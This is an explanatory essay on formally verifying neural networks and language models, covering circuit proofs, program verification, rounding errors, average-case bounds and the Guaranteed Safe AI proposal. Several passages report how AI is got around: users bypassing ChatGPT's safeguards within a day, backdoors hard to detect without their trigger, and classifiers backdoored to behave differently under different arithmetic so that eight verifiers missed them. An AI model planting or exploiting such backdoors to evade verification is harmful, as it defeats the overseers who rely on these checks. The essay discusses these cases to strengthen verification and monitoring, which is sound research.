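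Somani replaced softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear. For two scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the first weight is $(1 + s_1 - s_2)/2$, clipped to between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.6 and 0.2 give weights of 0.7 and 0.3, while any difference of 1 or more gives weights of 1 and 0. Somani also replaced GELU, GPT-2's smooth activation function, with a leaky ReLU. Together these changes raised the loss from 3.134 to 3.197.

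Layer normalisation was harder to replace. A piecewise-linear substitute raised the loss by 0.184 when it was the only change. It also caused incomplete proofs, because the perturbed vectors could cross from one linear piece into another. In one retrained small model, the robustness check returned "unknown" for half the inputs, although no input violated the requirement. Somani therefore replaced all 25 instances of normalisation with fixed rescalings during further training. This added only 0.009 to the loss of the sparsemax model.

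Attention still multiplied queries by keys, so Somani replaced selected heads with short programs that use only the tokens and their positions to choose where to attend. For example, a program could pick the most recent quotation mark. In the small models, removing normalisation reduced the number of logical conditions per connection from about 113,000 to 66,000, and installing programs reduced it to 31,000.

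### The quote-closing circuit

The final circuit in the GPT-2-sized model has three connections: from the token embeddings to the first feedforward layer, from that layer to a program head in the eighth layer, and from that head to the output. The declared list contains 1,280 prompts, half for each type of quotation mark.

A given prompt fixes the program's attention choice and the sign of each leaky ReLU's input, which the verifier computes in exact fractions. Only additions and multiplications by known numbers remain, so each token's score is an exact number, or a linear function of the perturbation when the verifier checks robustness.

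All 1,280 prompts passed the equivalence and invariance checks. Removing any one of the three connections changed the choice on 640 prompts. Robustness held for ε = 0.01 on every prompt, and the smallest certified radius was 0.01515. The checks took 66.61 seconds in total, whereas an earlier encoding needed about 494 seconds just to set up the problem for one prompt.

Discrete choices account for most of this speed, but they don't reduce the number of cases. The verifier fixes the choices separately for each prompt and never proves that two prompts lead to equivalent states. Apart from the one-time preparation, verification time grows in proportion to the number of prompts. Each takes about 0.04 seconds, so a million would take about 11 hours.

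### Brackets, bypasses and enumeration

The matching task with square and curly brackets did not produce a small circuit at this scale, even though it seems to need the same algorithm. Somani repeatedly chose circuits on one set of prompts and tested them on new ones:

| Prompts used to choose the circuit | New prompts | Correct for quotation marks | Correct for brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
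| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit in the last row was exact only because it kept 340 connections and all 144 attention heads, so a trained model doesn't necessarily handle a simple task in a small, separate part. The circuit's perfect score also comes from testing rather than from a proof.

After installing the programs, Somani trained the model further to restore its behaviour, but the model learned to work around them, and removing them no longer changed its choices. This happened even with 8,000 parameters. In the GPT-2-sized model, much of the bypass existed before this training. Removing the two original attention heads that the programs were meant to replace left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct, and the further training corrected the other 24.

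Somani then froze the rest of the model and trained only the weights that carry the programs' outputs. These weights have no effect without the programs, so training them can't create a new bypass. But the old bypass remains. Removing both program heads from the finished model again leaves 1,256 answers correct, and the verified circuit uses only one of those heads.

The proof covers the circuit running alone, with all other connections set to zero. It doesn't apply to the complete model, where the other connections also contribute to the scores. Running the complete model on all 1,280 prompts showed that it answers each one correctly. Somani states that the verified object is a rebuilt artifact and reports an input outside the list on which it fails.

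Enumeration is also enough to check most of the circuit's properties. Anyone can run the circuit on 1,280 prompts, compare its choices with the program's, and repeat this with each connection removed. Exact arithmetic rules out rounding errors in these comparisons. Only the robustness property covers infinitely many cases, and the formula for ρ is enough to check it without a search. In the final run, the solver's search took no measurable time. The robustness result applies only after the last layer, where the remaining computation is linear, so it does not cover a changed word in the prompt.

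A solver is more useful when the inputs are not already on a list. In a separate experiment, Somani fitted a small ReLU network to the behaviour of a quote-tracking circuit and proposed a program as an explanation. The program agreed with all the examples used to choose it, but the solver found that it gave the wrong answer on a three-symbol input, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks.

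### Programs for strings of any length

Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, prove properties for strings of every length, but they verify programs instead of trained networks. The programs are in C-RASP, a language that theorists developed to describe what transformers can compute. Each rule gives a number or a true-or-false value at every position, and the basic operation counts the positions so far at which a condition holds. Four rules are enough to recognise balanced brackets:

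- opens = the number of "[" so far
- closes = the number of "]" so far
- violation = opens < closes
- accept = opens equals closes, and no violation has occurred so far

The string "][" has one bracket of each kind, but its first symbol already causes a violation, so the program rejects it.

Jiang and colleagues translate these rules into Lustre, a language for embedded control software in which a variable can refer to its own previous value. A count becomes "the previous count, plus 1 if the condition holds here". A model checker called Kind 2 then uses SMT solvers to search for a proof. It can cover all lengths at once by induction, showing that a claim holds at the first position and carries over from each position to the next. The solver that Lee and colleagues used on their learned programs had to check each length separately.

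The state of a C-RASP program is discrete but not finite, because the counts have no upper limit. The proofs work because the program keeps a fixed number of variables and updates them with simple arithmetic. Proofs about unlimited text are therefore possible without a small set of states. However, no algorithm can answer such questions for every C-RASP program, so the checker will fail on some.

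In one experiment, the task was to find a simpler program equivalent to a given one. A search proposed candidates, and Kind 2 either proved the two programs equivalent or returned a string on which they differed, which the search then used as a new example. This succeeded for 15 of 18 languages within 300 seconds each, with each check usually taking two to four seconds. The languages included balanced brackets, a block of a's followed by equally many b's and c's, and four of the Tomita languages. The programs printed in the paper have 2 to 20 rules. In a harder experiment, the program had to fit labelled examples and accept only strings that a partial specification allows. The method succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages.

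An equivalence proof shows that the new program is correct only if the reference program is correct. The paper describes one language as the strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the printed program accepts those with at least as many b's as a's. This is probably a slip, but a new program proved equivalent to the printed one would have the same error.

C-RASP can't express parity, and the search never found an accurate program for it. Nothing yet links a trained transformer's weights to a C-RASP program either. Jiang and colleagues find their programs directly from examples or from another program. For comparison, they trained transformers on many of the same languages. On the seventh Tomita language, the transformer was right on 66 percent of strings of up to 50 symbols and 50 percent of strings of 51 to 100. A proof that the C-RASP program recognises this language correctly does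 not apply to that transformer.

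## What stands between small proofs and a large language model?

Somani's proof covers three connections in a transformer the size of GPT-2 small, on 1,280 prompts. Extending it to a whole language model and every prompt in D raises several problems, some of which have much better solutions than others.

### Joint states

The codebook model that Tamkin and colleagues trained on a machine with 100 states has four layers with four attention heads each. In one version, each of the 16 heads has a codebook of 2,000 codes and passes on a single code. The number of possible combinations at one token position is

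$$2{,}000^{16} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{52}$$

or roughly 10<sup>53</sup>. The feedforward layers in this version have no codebooks, but they add nothing to the count, because their outputs follow from the token and the codes.

No computer could check that many combinations, but most of them probably never occur. After a complete state number, the best possible prediction depends only on which of the 100 states that number represents. Halfway through a number, it depends on the previous state and the digit that followed, which gives 686 possibilities. With the start of the sequence included, distinguishing about 800 situations is enough for the best possible prediction.

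The trained model may distinguish more situations than it needs to, and no one seems to have published a count of the combinations it reaches. The nominal count is a poor estimate because it grows to about 10<sup>6,760</sup> over a full sequence of 128 digits, although only 10<sup>128</sup> such sequences exist. Counting the combinations reached on sampled sequences would be easy but would give only a lower limit.

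A proof could also avoid checking combinations by dealing with the parts separately. The 16 codebooks contain only 32,000 codes in total. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, show how much work this can save in a favourable case. They took a version of GPT-2 whose output-layer weights take only two values, and looked for weights whose signs could flip without changing any prediction on 23,735 declared contexts. For each context, they added up the largest effect each flip could have and compared the total with the winning token's lead. They found 50,623 such weights, so the proof covers about 10<sup>15,239</sup> combinations of flips without trying them one by one.

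Separate checks can be combined in the last, linear step because the effects add up there. Eamaz and Soltanalian warn that separate checks of each layer don't combine in an ordinary deep network, since a change in one layer alters the inputs of the next. The researchers can combine separate checks when a fixed router sends each input to only one of several parts. In one test with four parts and 24 possible settings for each, they had to examine 96 settings instead of 331,776 combinations.

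For a codebook model, a verifier could propagate the set of codes that each head might choose, without recording which codes occur together. This discrete counterpart of interval propagation would share its weakness of allowing combinations that no input produces. It is an open question whether the result would be tight enough to prove anything.

### Accumulating errors

Suppose a finite model predicts the network's next group correctly on 99.9 percent of steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that it is right throughout 1,000 steps is

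$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If errors are independent, the error rate per step would have to be about one in 100,000 for 99 percent of 1,000-step runs to be correct throughout. If errors are not independent, fewer runs may be correct at the same error rate. For example, if every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error at a random point, each step is right 99.9 percent of the time, but no run is correct throughout.

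The usual reply is that contraction erases errors, as it does in the latch. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error in the hidden state by at most λ and adds at most δ. If λ is below 1, the total error never exceeds δ/(1 − λ), which is 0.01 when δ = 0.001 and λ = 0.9. With the same δ, the error can reach 1 after 1,000 steps if λ = 1, or after 49 steps if λ = 1.1. Contraction helps if λ is below 1 for every allowed input and the remaining error is too small to push a state out of its group.

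Once the finite model is in the wrong group, contraction pulls it towards the wrong centre. Only an input that sends both groups to the same place can correct this, as "set" does in the latch but "hold" doesn't. If such an input arrives every ten steps on average, the finite model is in the wrong group only about 1 percent of the time. But the chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is still 63 percent, and a single error can hide a forbidden token. A language model also reads its own output, so a wrong token stays in the context.

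For a proof, then, contraction has to be strong enough to satisfy the containment condition, which rules out wrong transitions altogether.

### Inputs that nobody sampled

The limits of random testing apply to hidden states too. If a billion independently sampled states all fall into known groups, about 3 in a billion from the same source could still fall outside them. A service that processes a trillion tokens a day could then produce about 3,000 such states daily.

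In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recall that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. They also note that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. The hidden states of such a model could look normal on any sample.

The best reply is to use samples only to propose groups and leave the rest to a verifier. This requires a set of inputs that a program can handle as a whole. Agarwal and colleagues recommend sets with a compact description, such as a regular language, over sets defined only by a length limit.

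If the verifier can't prove that the model stays in the known groups, the developer could add a monitor that stops the model whenever a state falls outside them. An attacker could then cause refusals but couldn't get the model to continue from an unknown state. If 3 states in a billion fall outside the groups, the monitor would interrupt about 3 in a million ordinary answers of 1,000 tokens. The verifier would still have to prove that every state inside a group leads to an acceptable output, and the monitor would have to check the stored keys and values as well as the current vector.

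### Defining harm

The specification from the first section, which bans a list of tokens, is easy to write but hardly needs a proof, because a developer can set the probability of those tokens to zero before sampling. Proofs about hidden states are worth the effort only for requirements that a simple filter can't enforce, and these tend to be much harder to define.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world. The developer could instead forbid advice that the model "believes" to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a network. People also disagree about borderline cases. Harm is even harder to define when the model uses tools, because the same command to delete a folder can be harmless on a test machine and disastrous on a hospital server.

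The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't. The proposal's scale for specifications runs from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the ban on a list of tokens, are level 3.

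The proposal doesn't require understanding the network. If a language model designs a controller for a power plant, the verifier can check the controller without examining the model that produced it. Near-discrete states would matter mainly to someone who wants a guarantee about the network itself before it produces anything.

Critics doubt that the world model can be good enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson is "extremely skeptical" that such methods will soon give strong guarantees against major threats. One of Dickson's examples is the Mars lander Perseverance, where the proof covered the onboard software but not the landing.

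*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees may be enough for a safety proof. This applies over-approximation to the world instead of a network. The reply adds that a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a cautious backup system if they don't match.

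This answer is convincing for machines with a few measurable quantities. It is weaker for a chatbot, because a world model that allows for everything a reader might do will include some harm after almost any advice, and the proof will then fail. Ruling out the unlikely reactions requires evidence about people, and even good evidence isn't a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but a model accurate enough for such an AI could be far too complex for people to check.

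Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that it dropped plans to develop specialised AI for the work because general models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway. By May 2026 the programme had moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and proof. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity. The thesis lists many possible later ones, from operating systems to vaccine supply chains, but does not include proofs about language models.

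### Rounding and the order of addition

Most verifiers prove facts about a network that computes with exact numbers, whereas deployed networks round after each operation. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 − 2<sup>24</sup> equals 0 when computed from left to right, because 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 rounds back to 2<sup>24</sup>. In the order 2<sup>24</sup> − 2<sup>24</sup> + 1, the result is 1.

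Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like this to build image classifiers with backdoors that respond to the computing environment. One classifier was right on 98.11 percent of test images in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Others behaved differently depending on the software library or the number of images processed together. Each of the eight verifiers in the study, including β-CROWN, a component of the tool that won the 2025 competition, missed some of these backdoors.

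Those networks were sabotaged. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also tested three ordinary image classifiers, using a formally verified certifier. The search found false certificates only for changes to the image of about two millionths or less, and none for changes of the usual size. Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of one classifier and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. In 32-bit arithmetic, at least 24 of those certificates were false.

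Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error separately. The original certifier approves an image if the right label's lead is larger than any change to the input could remove. The new one also requires the lead to exceed the worst effect of rounding, roughly

$$\text{lead} > L\varepsilon + \text{rounding bound}$$

where ε is the size of the allowed change and L limits how fast the lead can fall. This cost few certificates on four of the five image and tabular tasks and takes milliseconds per input. It covers simple feedforward networks, so transformers would need new bounds for attention and normalisation.

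Different processors also add numbers in different orders, which can change a large language model's output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compares 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that with common 16-bit arithmetic, reasoning models' answers diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem. A proof about "the model" therefore has to state which hardware and software it covers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that the standard files for exchanging networks don't contain enough of this information, and that some researchers verify the network as a C program instead.

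Szász and colleagues prove that bounds are valid for a deployed network if the verifier follows the network's fixed order of operations and rounds the same way. Cooper and colleagues have built part of what this requires, code that fixes the order of additions in a model's linear layers. It gave bit-identical results on three generations of processors in all seven test cases. Attention and normalisation still use other code.

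Near-discrete states would also help with rounding errors. With 32-bit arithmetic and no fixed order of operations, the processors' results differed by at most five millionths of the output's scale, while each group in the latch tolerates errors of 0.09. Rounding is a problem only for states near a border. For example, if two codes in a codebook match a vector almost equally well, rounding can decide which one the network picks, and a proof has to cover both choices. Even so, rounding seems closer to being solved than the other obstacles.

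### Guarantees about averages

Developers who can't prove a requirement for every prompt may settle for a bound on average behaviour. Eamaz and Soltanalian calculated such bounds for six language models with 11,072 parameters each, which read 32 characters of Shakespeare and predict the next one. With 95 percent confidence, the average loss is at most 5.04 to 5.36 bits per character, depending on the model. The measured losses were 3.28 to 3.63 bits. Guessing uniformly among the 65 possible characters would give a loss of 6.02 bits.

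The gap between the measured loss and the bound depends mainly on a penalty for complexity:

$$\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

K measures the length of the model's description, δ is the accepted chance of error, and m is the number of sampled excerpts. Each model takes about 87,600 bits to describe, and m is one million. A model with 410 million 4-bit parameters would need almost 19 billion independent excerpts to keep the penalty the same.

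Discreteness reduces the penalty slightly. When a network rounds its internal values, many sets of weights behave identically, so Eamaz and Soltanalian base the penalty on the shared behaviour instead of the individual weights. This lowered the penalty by about 6,900 bits with 4-bit internal values and 2,600 bits with 8-bit ones. But the 4-bit models predicted less well, so their final bounds were worse.

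A bound on an average guarantees little about particular inputs. Under a bound of 5.04 bits, a model could still do as badly as possible on half of the excerpts if it did perfectly on the rest. These bounds also apply only to excerpts from one fixed text.

Ordinary testing would have given tighter bounds in this case. The models were fixed before the sampling began, so a test on 50,000 fresh excerpts would put the upper limit only about 0.08 bits above the measured loss. But the certificates hold for all possible models at once, including one a developer picks because it did well on the same sample.

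### AI systems that write proofs

AI systems can now do much of the work that people did for the compact proofs in the previous section. Murray developed the main ideas of the rounding method in discussion with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and used both systems to write the proofs in Rocq, a proof-checking program. Murray reviewed the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the main theorems, and relied on Rocq to check every individual step.

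As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more and more on specifications and assumptions. Trust in Murray's work already depends on them. The Rocq proofs assume several standard facts about matrices, and the certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program, also written with AI, that has no formal proof, so the checked theorems guarantee its results only if they accurately describe that program.

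Writing proofs faster doesn't necessarily make them shorter. Verifying ReLU networks is coNP-hard, so if every true requirement had a proof that a computer could check in polynomial time, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most theorists doubt. If they are right, some true requirements have no short proof, so even a very capable AI couldn't find one.

Even a proof with a simple plan can take a lot of computation. A million groups and 50,000 tokens would require 50 billion containment checks. At one second each, these would take about 1,600 years on one processor, or two months on 10,000. Even if an AI system wrote the plan in a minute, the checks would take just as long.

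AI could shorten the proof by finding a better grouping or a lemma that covers thousands of tokens at once. Ammann's programme relies on certificates of this kind, which are hard to find but quick to check. AI can find a short proof for an existing language model only if one exists, but it could also help design and train new networks that have short proofs.
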